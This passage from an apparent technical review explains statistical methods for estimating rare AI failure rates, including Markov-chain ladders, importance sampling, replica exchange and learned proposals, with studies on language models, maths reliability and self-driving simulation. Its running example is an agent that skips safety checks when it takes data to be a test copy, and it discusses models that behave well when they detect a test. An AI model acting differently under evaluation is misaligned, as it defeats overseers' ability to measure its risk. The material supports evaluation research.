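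Neither of the other two timescales includes changes over months of deployment, such as new users or new tools. Running the Markov chain for longer cannot reveal these changes, because every step uses the system and inputs that the evaluator fixed at the start.

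## Checking for hidden slow variables and correcting for them

The agent that skips safety checks is a good test case for methods for detecting hidden slow variables. In state A, the agent takes the data to be live, and in state B, it takes the data to be a test copy. A sampler that stays in state A misses the failures in state B and gives a failure rate of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹. A useful method should warn the evaluator about this thousandfold underestimate.

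### Several chains from different starts

The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares several chains that sample the same distribution. Suppose each chain has n samples after the evaluator discards the early ones. Let W be the average of the variances within the chains, and V the variance of the chains' means. Then

R̂ = √((n − 1)/n + V/W)

If the chains have all settled into the same distribution, their means hardly differ and R̂ is close to 1. The usual cutoff, which Dorman and colleagues also used, is 1.1.

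This cutoff is lenient. An R̂ of 1.1 means V is about 21% of W. The mean of k independent samples has variance W/k, so the chain means scatter as much as they would if each chain had only about five independent samples.

R̂ also depends on which quantity the evaluator computes it for. Suppose ten chains sample the agent in a high window and never change state, with seven in state A and three in state B. R̂ for the score is only 1.05, and no other split of the ten chains makes it higher. On average, runs in state A skip 0.11 more checks than the window requires and runs in state B skip 0.46 more, a small difference compared with the variation inside each chain. If the evaluator instead records 1 for state B and 0 for state A, W is zero, V is not, and R̂ is infinite. So it makes sense to compute R̂ for many features of a run, such as the claims in its first message, its length and the tools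 it uses.

None of this helps if every chain is stuck in the same state. Ten chains that start from ordinary runs have only about a 1% chance of including one in state B, and adding more such chains helps little. The evaluator should therefore start some chains from failures found in other ways, such as failures produced by an altered model or written by a person.

In Dorman and colleagues' experiment, each chain keeps its first new token through all ten bias strengths, because the earliest cut their pseudocode allows comes after that token. This probably did no harm in the main experiment, because the opening ends in "rhinoc" and the model will almost always continue with "eros". With an opening that allows many first words, ten chains would sample at most ten of them.

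### Going up the ladder and coming down

The next check is for hysteresis, and involves running the ladder in both directions and comparing the results window by window. In the agent example, the two stuck samplers give shares of 0.1 and 0.32. With 10,000 independent samples per window, the relative errors are about 3% and 1.5%, so the disagreement is obvious in every window.

The downward run needs an independent starting point, such as a failure found in another way. If the evaluator instead reverses direction at the top and continues from the last text, the sampler is still in state A. The estimate for every window is again 0.1, so the two runs agree at 10⁻¹². Even with an independent start, the check can miss a third state that neither run enters. It also doubles the amount of sampling.

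### How often things change

The autocorrelation time, used earlier for thinning samples, measures how many steps it takes for a variable's value to become nearly uncorrelated with its earlier value. The evaluator can estimate this time from a quarter of the chain, then half, then the whole chain. If the estimate keeps growing, the chain is too short to measure the autocorrelation time.

This check works only for variables that have changed at least a few times during the chain. In window 6 of the agent's ladder, the hidden state has a relaxation time of about 50 million steps, and a chain of 40,000 steps has less than a one in 1,000 chance of accepting even one new first message. If it accepts none, the hidden state stays constant and has no measurable autocorrelation, while the score may appear to settle within a few hundred steps.

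When the samples are text, the evaluator can find the problem without knowing what the slow variable is, by counting the accepted proposals at each cut position. If no accepted proposal in a window rewrote the first message, the window contains only the first messages its chains began with. This doesn't prove that the first message affects the failure, but it gives the evaluator a specific variable to check.

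### Uneven weights

For runs from an altered model, the evaluator should check the largest weight and the effective sample size. It is a bad sign if the estimate changes greatly when the highest-weight failure is left out, or jumps whenever a new high-weight failure appears.

Long answers easily cause this. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 300 tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of 5.2. If the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed, even 1,000 failures will typically give an estimate less than a tenth of the true value, because the weights that make up most of the true average are too rare to appear. The check would usually reveal this, since a single run would contribute about half of the estimate.

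Some unevenness in the weights is normal. While training their altered models, Yang and colleagues aimed for an effective sample size of only a tenth of the number of failures. The failures with the highest weights are also worth reading, because the altered model produces them too rarely compared with the others, and an unfamiliar kind of failure among them may be the only sign of a badly covered route. Yang and colleagues print several examples with high weights, including "the village was fooling itself", from a test that required the words "the", "was" and "village".

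In the two-route example, however, all the observed weights were equal and the estimate was still half the true rate. Weights don't help with the agent's ladder either, because they depend only on the score.

### A second proposal

A badly covered route usually makes the estimate too low. The evaluator can therefore repeat the estimate with a second altered model, which may cover that route better. Yang and colleagues used different penalties to train two models to produce text that their classifier flags as profane. The models produced such text at different frequencies and with different distributions of weights, but their estimates were 0.98 and 0.94 times the reference rate.

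Two methods can also agree by coincidence. One event Yang and colleagues tested was the appearance of the word fragment "atten", which has a reference rate of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. Their method gave 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ and Dorman and colleagues' chains gave 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. The two estimates differ by about 1%, but both are 35% too low. The chains found fewer than ten occurrences, so the close match was probably luck, but an evaluator without the reference rate might have taken it as evidence that both were accurate.

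The two proposals should differ in kind, because two models that use the same activation shift, or that were tuned on the same pilot failures, may miss the same routes to failure. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to build an unsafe model.

The evaluator can also take failures from the second model and compute the weights they would have had under the first model. This takes little computation, because the models only have to score finished texts. In the two-route example, a failure by the first route has a weight of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ and a failure by the second has a weight of 1. One example of the second route would therefore show that the first model covers it about six million times less well than the first route. The example could come from any source, even a person, provided the original agent might plausibly have produced it.

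### Planted events

An evaluator can also test the whole procedure on events with known rates. Yang and colleagues' method of adding up next-token probabilities makes such events easy to create. Each ordinary run records a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so they could get reference rates for all the tokens from the same set of about a million runs.

To look for a hidden slow variable, the evaluator should choose events that depend on the opening, such as one word appearing among the first five tokens and another near the end. For events with several tokens, Yang and colleagues wait until only one required token is missing, then add up the model's probabilities for that token. The other tokens must actually appear in the run, so the reference estimates are less precise than for single tokens. With 512,000 ordinary runs, the rarest three-token events had standard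 errors of 7% and 9%, compared with about 1% for the rarest single tokens with twice as many runs.

The evaluator could plant 20 such events and count how many of the 95% intervals miss the known rate. About one miss is normal, while four or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Many misses on events that depend on the opening, but few on other events, would suggest that the opening is changing slowly during sampling.

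Passing this test shows that the procedure can find the planted events, but the real failure may happen in ways unlike any of them. In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues estimated the rates of five events using a model trained to write the word "connect". The error was lowest for "connect" alone and rose when they either allowed other words as alternatives or required further words. A procedure can therefore do well on the event it was built for and worse on a failure that takes forms nobody planned for.

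### Waiting times

For waiting times from metadynamics, chemists have a separate check. In *Assessing the Reliability of the Dynamics Reconstructed from Metadynamics*, Salvalaglio, Tiwary and Parrinello (2014) test whether the corrected times follow an exponential distribution, as they should if a molecule has the same chance of crossing in every unit of time. The check has three steps:

1. Run many independent simulations and convert each crossing time to ordinary time.
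2. Fit the curve 1 − e^(−t/μ), where μ is the average waiting time, to the share of simulations that have crossed by time t.
3. Use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, to decide whether the gap is too large to be chance.

A poor collective variable often makes the gap large, because it stretches the long waiting times more than the short ones. The evaluator can then choose a better variable, add penalties less often, or use only the early crossings, as in short-time infrequent metadynamics.

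The same idea could apply to an agent that works for many turns. Suppose 90% of runs take an average of 10,000 turns to fail, and the other 10% are in a hidden bad condition and take an average of only 100. The largest gap between the distribution of failure times and a single exponential curve is then about 0.09. With 20 runs, the gap would have to be about 0.3 to be significant at the 5% level, so the evaluator would need more than 200 runs to have a reasonable chance of noticing the bad condition.

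The test also misses any state that the simulations never enter. If every simulation follows the same slow route, the times can fit an exponential curve perfectly even though a faster route exists.

### Why a sample cannot certify its own coverage

Yang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an artificial example that has a known answer. The proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region and rarely samples the other. They draw many batches from the proposal and use each batch to estimate the divergence χ², which measures how unevenly the proposal covers the failures. Most batches contain no samples from the neglected side, so most estimates are far too low.

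For example, suppose half of the original model's failures are type 1 and half are type 2, but 99.9% of the altered model's failures are type 1. The true χ² is then about 249, so the effective sample size is only 1/250 of the number of failures. A batch of 100 failures has a 90% chance of containing only type 1. If all type 1 failures have the same weight, such a batch gives a measured effective sample size of 100 and a measured χ² of zero, even though its estimate of the failure rate is about half the true one.

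A type that makes up a share a of the original model's failures and a share e of the altered model's contributes a²/e to 1 + χ². A smaller e increases this contribution and makes the type less likely to appear in the batch. The types with the worst coverage therefore cause the most error and are the hardest to observe.

In the same example, Yang and colleagues also estimated a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the altered model's share to the original's, and their estimates were close to the true value. With the numbers above, the true value is 0.685, and a batch with only type 1 gives 0.692. But an evaluator cannot use this divergence to certify coverage, because calculating it for the failures requires the failure rate itself.

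More samples from the same altered model reveal only the routes to failure that it takes reasonably often. If it takes a route once in 10⁹ runs, a test with a million runs will almost certainly miss it. To rule the route out, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as plain samples, failures from another source, or an argument from how the system works. If N plain samples contain no failure, they at least give the 3/N limit on the failure rate, which doesn't depend on the altered model.

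### Exchanging texts between chains

If the checks reveal a slow variable, the evaluator can change how the sampler moves. In replica exchange, which Dorman and colleagues list as a possible improvement, chains with different bias strengths run side by side and occasionally swap their texts. Suppose chain i has bias strength bᵢ and a text with score sᵢ, and chain j has bias strength bⱼ and a text with score sⱼ. The swap goes ahead with probability

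min(1, e^((bᵢ − bⱼ)(sⱼ − sᵢ)))

For example, if a chain with strength 0.2 holds a text with a score of 6 and a chain with strength 0.3 holds one with a score of 10, they swap with probability e^(−0.4), or 67%. If the more strongly biased chain holds the text with the lower score, they always swap. This rule keeps every chain's distribution correct, and swapping requires no new text. With hard-edged windows, two chains can swap whenever both texts lie in both windows.

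Moving between windows lets a run change its first message where the bias is weak and then carry it to windows where the bias is stronger. The agent's sampler needs about 30 billion steps to replace the first message in window 11, but only about 100 in window 0. Only one new first message in a thousand puts the agent in state B, so across all twelve windows a new state B run appears about once every 70,000 steps per chain. If most of these runs move up before the sampler replaces their first message, 7 million steps per chain would bring about a hundred of them. That might be enough for an error of around 10%, and it would take 84 million proposals in total. Plain counting would need 10¹¹ complete runs.

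Replica exchange requires neighbouring windows to overlap enough for swaps to succeed. If a text moves up and down the ladder at random, the number of successful swaps it needs to cross is roughly the square of the number of windows, or about 144 for twelve windows. Replica exchange doesn't help much if state B is too rare to appear even in the lowest windows.

### Adding or learning the missing variable

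An evaluator who knows the slow variable can add it to the collective variable. For the agent, this means running one ladder in state A and another in state B. With 10,000 independent samples in each of the 24 windows, the state B ladder gives 10⁻⁶ with an error of about 5%. The evaluator also needs the share of ordinary runs in state B, which takes 100,000 runs to measure to within 10%. The total is 340,000 samples for an overall error of about 11%. This is far less sampling than replica exchange needs, but only because the evaluator already knows what to separate.

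Time-lagged independent component analysis, or TICA, looks for slow variables in the samples themselves. The evaluator records many features at each step, such as word counts or the model's activations. TICA then finds the weighted combination z, with its average subtracted, that best keeps its value over a chosen number of steps, τ. It does this by maximising

λ = average of z(t) z(t + τ) / average of z(t)²

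The relaxation time of the combination is −τ / ln λ. For example, if λ is 0.9 at a lag τ of 100 steps, the relaxation time is about 950 steps. The evaluator can then use the slowest combinations as collective variables.

Deep-TICA, the method of Bonati, Piccini and Parrinello, combines the features with a neural network, so the combination can be more complex than a weighted sum. It starts with a simulation that either is biased along an imperfect variable or covers a range of temperatures. The network learns the slow changes from that simulation, and a new simulation biases them directly. Bonati and colleagues applied the method to a small molecule, the folding of a miniature protein and the formation of a crystal.

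However, TICA can only find a variable that changes in the data. In windows 0 to 2 of the agent's ladder, ten chains of 40,000 steps would enter state B about six times in total, and they would almost never enter it in the higher windows. The evaluator would therefore have to learn the variable where the bias is weak and use it where the bias is strong. Six visits provide little data for this, and the analysis would also pick up slow features unrelated to failure. The language-model studies discussed so far have not tried this approach.

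### Rewriting the beginning or the middle

A text sampler can also use proposals that change the slow part directly. The simplest option is to cut the text near the beginning more often. For texts of fixed length, this doesn't change the acceptance rule if the choice of cut doesn't depend on the text. But under a strong bias, the sampler will still reject nearly all of these proposals.

Keeping the ending avoids this. Divide the text into a beginning u, a middle m and an ending v, and let the model write a new middle m′ of the same length from the beginning alone. The sampler should then accept the change with probability

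min(1, e^(b(s′ − s)) × p(v | u, m′) / p(v | u, m))

where b is the bias strength, and s and s′ are the old and new scores. The ratio on the right is large if the old ending fits the new middle well, and small if it doesn't. To replace the first message, the evaluator leaves u empty.

For the agent, an ending that skips eleven checks is hundreds of thousands of times more probable in state B than in state A, so the sampler accepts nearly every proposed change from A to B. The model proposes such a change once in a thousand attempts, so the relaxation time is about 1,000 attempts. If one step in ten is such an attempt, window 11 needs about 10,000 steps instead of 30 billion.

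That calculation assumes the rest of the run would fit either first message. If a later message says the data is live, the rest of the run becomes extremely improbable once the first message calls the data a test copy, and the sampler will reject the change. Dorman and colleagues suggest infilling models, which write a passage to fit the text on both sides. The acceptance rule must then also include the infilling model's probabilities for the old and new passages.

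Dorman and colleagues point out that these proposals also require the original model's token probabilities. An evaluator who can only request completions through a commercial interface cannot compute this ratio, but can still cut earlier or use replica exchange.

### An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹²

Angell and colleagues' estimate for Phi-4 is a good one to try these checks on. They estimated a probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² that the model would give a harmful answer to a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Their main test used 1,000 weighted answers per request and a later check on rewordings used 500, while the plain counts used 10,000.

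With 1,000 answers, an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² means that the weights of all the harmful answers add up to 5 × 10⁻⁹. A harmful answer that the altered model was no more likely to write than Phi-4 would have a weight of at least 1, so one such answer would raise the estimate to at least 10⁻³, about 200 million times higher. If Phi-4 and the altered model each produced some other kind of harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁷, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one, and the true rate would be about 20,000 times the estimate.

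The published comparison with plain counting cannot settle the matter, since besides leaving out plain counts of zero, it raises all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to that value. Before relying on the number, an evaluator should ask:

1. How many of the weighted answers were harmful, and how much of the total weight came from the heaviest one? A few harmful answers, or one dominant weight, would make even the order of magnitude doubtful.
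2. Does the estimate stay the same with 10,000 or 100,000 answers from the altered model? A steady rise would mean that the smaller sample had missed the heavier weights.
3. Did the altered model suit this request? Angell and colleagues used the same settings for every request. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, their estimate was 0.0, although one rewording had an estimated rate of 0.14. The zero probably means that the altered version of Qwen produced no harmful answers to the original wording.
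4. Does an altered model of a different kind give a similar rate?
5. What weights do harmful answers from other sources have? The worst rewording of the request has an estimated rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ for Phi-4, so 10,000 plain answers to it should include about 15 harmful ones. The evaluator could score these as answers to the original wording, under both Phi-4 and the altered model. A weight far above those already found would reveal poor coverage.
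6. How often does the judge flag a harmless answer? If it did so three times in 100,000 answers to every request, about 74% of requests would have no flagged answer in 10,000 draws, close to the 73% observed for Phi-4. The plain counts therefore cannot rule out an error rate millions of times higher than the estimate. The altered model seldom refuses, so it would rarely produce the harmless refusals that the judge might wrongly flag.
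7. How accurate are the computed probabilities? A consistent error of 0.01 in the logarithm of each token's ratio changes the weight of a 300-token answer by a factor of 20.

It is quite possible that Phi-4 almost never gives the kind of harmful answer that the altered model writes to this request, but the evidence that its total rate of harmful answers is that low is much weaker. If none of the 10,000 plain answers to this request was harmful, the 95% upper limit on the total rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60 million times the estimate. An evaluator could reasonably report that limit, and give the estimate as the rate for the failures that the altered model found.

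## Rare failures over many inputs and simulated environments

Most of the methods so far keep the request fixed and let only the model's random choices vary. An operator usually cares about the average failure rate p̄ over everything users send, so the evaluator has to sample the inputs as well. If D(x) is the probability of an input x in use, and Q(x) is its probability under the proposal distribution, a failure on that input has the importance weight

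w(x) = D(x) / Q(x)

The unaltered model answers every sampled input, so its token probabilities cancel and the evaluator doesn't need them. The evaluator does need a value of D(x) for every input they might sample. When the request is fixed, the model supplies the target distribution exactly. A distribution of inputs has to come from somewhere else, and any mistake in it carries over to the estimate. If the inputs that cause failures are three times as common as D implies, the true rate is three times the estimate, no matter how many samples the evaluator draws or how even the weights are.

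A log of past requests only partly solves this. It is a sample from D, but it doesn't give the probability of a request that nobody has sent yet. Evaluators therefore usually define D with a formula or a program.

### Rare next words

Wu and Hilton (2024) first posed the problem in this form for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They always took the model's most likely next token, which removes the randomness of sampling, and counted a failure when it was one particular token. Whether a given input fails is then fixed, so p̄ is the probability of drawing an input that fails.

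The experiments used eight explicitly defined input distributions, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another Spanish words at their usual frequencies, and another fragments of Python code that end in a colon. The tokens in an input are independent, so its probability D(x) is the product of the token probabilities. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers.

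To get reference rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They selected up to 256 tokens per case with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 samples. With that many samples, plain counting would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

Two of their four methods are importance samplers. They both favour inputs that raise the target token's logit, the number a model computes for each token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The simpler sampler keeps the input tokens independent and changes the probability of token v at position i to

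qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) × e^(sᵢ(v)/T)

Here pᵢ(v) is the original probability of v at position i, and sᵢ(v) estimates how much putting v there raises the target logit. A lower temperature T means a stronger bias. The estimates come from gradients, averaged over inputs from the current proposal and updated after every batch of 256.

This sampler misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a target token that becomes likely only when the last two input tokens match. The other sampler is a Markov chain that samples inputs in proportion to D(x)e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target logit for the whole input. It changes one position at a time and uses the gradient to propose promising replacements.

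The chain uses a single bias strength, so Wu and Hilton had to estimate the constant Z, the average of e^(M/T) over ordinary inputs, from biased samples alone. They used the fact that 1/Z is the average of e^(−M/T) over the biased distribution. That average can depend heavily on ordinary inputs, which a strongly biased chain seldom visits. A ladder of windows would avoid this problem, but Wu and Hilton report that most of the error came from other steps.

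The remaining two methods estimate the probability of failure without searching for failures. Wu and Hilton explain why this might be necessary with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so an importance sampler would return zero. But the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

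For a language model, the equivalent is to record the activations on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to them, and extrapolate into the tail. A cruder version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit. If the gap averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, it must be six standard deviations smaller than average for the target logit to be the highest, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

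The other version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each final activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,000 runs give about 4 billion artificial activations. If both parts contribute equally to the rare output, estimating a rate p takes about 1/√p runs, or 10,000 for a rate of 10⁻⁸. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated, but the method needs the stronger condition that they are independent. When Wu and Hilton used many more runs, the method improved at first, then levelled off at a worse accuracy than the samplers, so the independence assumption was probably limiting it.

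They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, this is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two rates and is larger for underestimates. It is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve, ap̂ᶜ + b. The table shows the average losses over the eight input distributions.

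| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat both extrapolations for every model size. The Markov chain did better than the independent-token sampler on the largest model, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens. But the ranking varied between distributions, with the independent-token sampler doing better on Spanish words for all three models and the chain doing better on hexadecimal characters.

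None of these methods is accurate in absolute terms. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to every estimate being 3.8 times too low, or 11 times too high. The best constant guess has a loss of 2.62, equivalent to every estimate being 5.3 times too low, or 36 times too high.

Wu and Hilton left out more advanced samplers because they were more interested in extrapolation, according to *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, where they did the work. They hope to train models to have lower estimated failure rates. With an importance sampler, this means finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an extrapolated estimate could in principle lower the rate of a failure that nobody can find.

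One such failure would come from a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. ARC proposes defining a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs from that distribution. The estimate could reveal that the behaviour exists, provided that the definition of a catastrophe is strict enough that the model would not meet it by accident. It would not measure how often users encounter the failure, because their requests don't come from this distribution.

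Searches for harmful inputs can also supply proposals. Wu and Hilton adapted their Markov chain from a method for finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training, and they point out that any such search can become an importance sampler if the evaluator can compute the weights. But *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) proves that, for sequences of independent symbols, the best proposal for finding the least surprising failure can differ from the best one for estimating the total failure rate.

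The inputs in these tests were strings of unrelated tokens, and a developer worried about a single output token could block it. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second generative model to define D, which would give realistic requests with known probabilities. The result would then be the failure rate on that model's approximation of user requests.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

The fitted curve in Wu and Hilton's scoring relies on the true rates, which an evaluator of a real failure doesn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects to this and proposes a loss that works on the raw estimates, including zeros:

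loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrated from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive almost exactly the same penalty. The penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times as large at α = 2, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss if ε is zero, and a hundred times as large at α = 3. An optional factor gives more weight to the rarest events. For any of these settings, the expected loss is lowest when the estimator reports its actual expected value, which is the defining property of a proper scoring rule.

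The paper recommends α = 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

The loss for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. With α = 1.5 and the paper's ε of 3.5 × 10⁻¹², this loss is about 30 when the true rate is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. A method's average loss can therefore depend mainly on how often it returns zero for the more common events. However, the ranking of the methods stayed the same when the researchers varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

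They also introduce a method that applies adaptive multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. It records the final activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs, rescales them, and models them with a heavy-tailed distribution, treating the coordinates as independent. Splitting then starts from 2,000 of the recorded activations. Each activation's score is the target logit minus the largest other logit. Each level replaces the lowest-scoring 60% with copies of the rest, and a Markov chain then varies all 2,000.

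Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. With 900 chain steps per activation at each level, this requires roughly 40 million evaluations for one token, although each evaluation uses only the last step of the model.

The method avoids importance weights, but it estimates the rate under the fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from the rate under D. Some activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible input. The hexadecimal inputs gave several severe underestimates, which the researchers traced to a poor fit in the tail rather than slow movement of the chain. The table gives the losses at α = 1.5 for two of the eight distributions.

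| Inputs | Layers | Importance sampling, Markov chain | Importance sampling, independent tokens | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python ending in a colon | 1 | 127 | 279 | 58 | 6.2 |
| Python ending in a colon | 2 | 361 | 556 | 48 | 12.6 |
| Python ending in a colon | 4 | 152 | 768 | 34 | 11.1 |
| Hexadecimal | 1 | 118 | 539 | 53 | 35 |
| Hexadecimal | 2 | 137 | 1,141 | 66 | 273 |
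| Hexadecimal | 4 | 309 | 1,520 | 46 | 134 |

Even the best methods make large errors. A loss of 6.2 is equivalent to every estimate being 24 times too high, and a loss of 58 to every estimate being nearly 1,000 times too high.

Across all eight distributions, activation splitting had the lowest loss at α = 1.5 on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about the same loss as Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Choosing a method by its score at α = 2 therefore favors overestimates, which is sensible in a catastrophic-risk audit but can waste effort elsewhere.

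The methods that performed best for Wu and Hilton did badly on this test, probably in large part because the new loss penalizes them for every zero that the fitted curve used to hide. The change of score does not bias the importance samplers. Averaged over enough repeats, the independent-token sampler approaches the true rate, while the activation methods would converge to the rate for the wrong distribution. But an evaluator who can do only one run, and gets zero, learns little about whether the rate is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹.

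The paper also corrects a numerical error in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and the correction improves that method's results. Wu and Hilton had noticed small bugs in the same part of their code but didn't expect them to affect their findings. Their published figures therefore somewhat understate how well extrapolation can do, though it might not have beaten the samplers even without the error.

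The reference rates are also uncertain. A token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference rate has a standard error of about 48%. That error is small compared with the errors of the estimates, which varied from token to token by between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude.

### Failures that share an input

Real failures that cluster in a few kinds of input can be much easier to find than random tokens. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for such clusters in school mathematics problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

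They wrote nine problem templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 variants, and they defined D as the uniform distribution over the variants. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times, up to 24, and they used the majority answer.

The failures clustered on particular input values. In one template, a juggler has a number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the last fraction was 2/7, one of 31 possible values. In one of these failures, the model calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. In a recipe problem, 86% of Qwen's failures involved one cup of water, which led it to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

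Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal distribution that gives such values higher probability. The blanks are sampled independently, and each of ten rounds moves every blank's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the frequencies of its values in the weighted failures.

A share λ of the final samples comes from the original distribution. This caps the weights at 1/λ and gives some protection against kinds of failure that the proposal has not learned. With λ at 0.1, about 100,000 of a million samples come from that distribution. If none of these fails in a new way, the 95% upper limit on the rate of new failures is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is still three times the five-nines rate.

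Plain counting needed between 0.95 and 156 times as many samples as the learned proposals to give a confidence interval of the same width, so the learned proposals were slightly less efficient in the worst case. Most savings were more than twofold, and few were above twentyfold. The fraction 2/7 causes 82% of the failures, but the remaining 18% limit how much sampling it more often can save. Using the best possible frequency for 2/7 and leaving everything else alone would give only about a threefold saving. The learned proposal also changed how often values appeared in the other blanks, and with 24 votes it needed 4.5 to 5.4 times fewer samples than plain counting.

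The 156-fold saving came from a template about harvesting fruit, where Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. With the largest number of votes, the reported concentration measures are at their maximum for both numbers, so practically every failure involved the same pair. Only one problem in 540 contains that pair, so a proposal wastes few samples once it finds the pair. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the saving to 83-fold.

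More votes generally made the method more effective, because voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors the model makes consistently. For Qwen on one template, the saving rose from 3.7-fold with four votes to 16-fold with 16 votes. This reliance on voting limits how far the results apply to ordinary use, where people usually see a single answer. Kim and colleagues expect smaller savings without voting.

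The savings are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues stored many answers to every problem in advance and simulated the tests by drawing from them. This gave them an accurate reference rate, which they used to identify the settings with reliable confidence intervals. They then reported the most efficient of those settings. An evaluator with a new problem could not select settings this way. With only 100,000 variants, the evaluator could also run them all, so the method is more useful for templates with too many variants to run.

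The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues estimated from observed failures was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, a reliability of 99.983%. For combinations of model and template with no failures, they give an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the five-nines failure rate of 10⁻⁵. They calculated that limit by applying the standard formula for zero observed failures to a million draws from the stored answers, so it does not fully account for how new answers might differ. The study therefore supports the method at failure rates of about one in a few thousand, but does not test it at an actual rate of 10⁻⁵.

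Its comparison of models is more convincing. On a problem about fish, with 16 votes, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. All three would probably get nearly perfect scores on an ordinary benchmark of a thousand questions.

These rates depend on the choice of a uniform D. With 24 votes, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the juggling problem was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. If 82% of those failures involve 2/7, and that fraction appears one tenth as often in users' questions as in the template's, the rate falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁵.

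### Simulated traffic

Engineers who test self-driving cars faced this problem before evaluators of language models did. Crashes are too rare to estimate their rate from road tests, so engineers simulate traffic, make dangerous situations more common, and reweight the crashes to correct for this. An input here is a sequence of events, including where the other cars start and when they brake or change lanes. D is the simulator's model of ordinary traffic.

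In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues tested a complete driving system this way, including the neural networks that interpret its camera images. They learned a model of ordinary highway driving from recordings of real traffic, then used the cross-entropy method to find a proposal that produced crashes more often. With this proposal, they estimated the crash rate 2 to 20 times faster than with plain simulation.

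Feng and colleagues reported a much larger speed-up in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and left the traffic unaltered the rest of the time. Unaltered moments have a ratio of 1, which keeps the weights manageable over a long drive. During training, they also removed the uneventful moments, which would otherwise have overwhelmed the few that matter. They tested a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The two speed-ups are not directly comparable, because each depends on how rare crashes are and how the test defines them.

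Neither speed-up measures how closely the simulated crash rate matches the rate on real roads. Recordings can confirm how often drivers brake hard or follow too closely, but contain very few crashes. A simulator can also match the recordings on every separate measure and still get the crash rate wrong if it leaves out something that makes several dangers occur together.

Weather is an obvious example. Suppose a crash requires both a blinded camera and a car ahead that brakes late. It rains 5% of the time. In rain, each of the two has a probability of 0.01 per trip, and in dry weather 0.0005. Averaged over all weather, each has a probability of 9.75 × 10⁻⁴. A simulator without rain might reproduce these averages exactly but treat the two events as independent, which gives a crash rate of

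(9.75 × 10⁻⁴)² = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

With rain included, the rate is

0.05 × 0.01² + 0.95 × 0.0005² = 5.2 × 10⁻⁶

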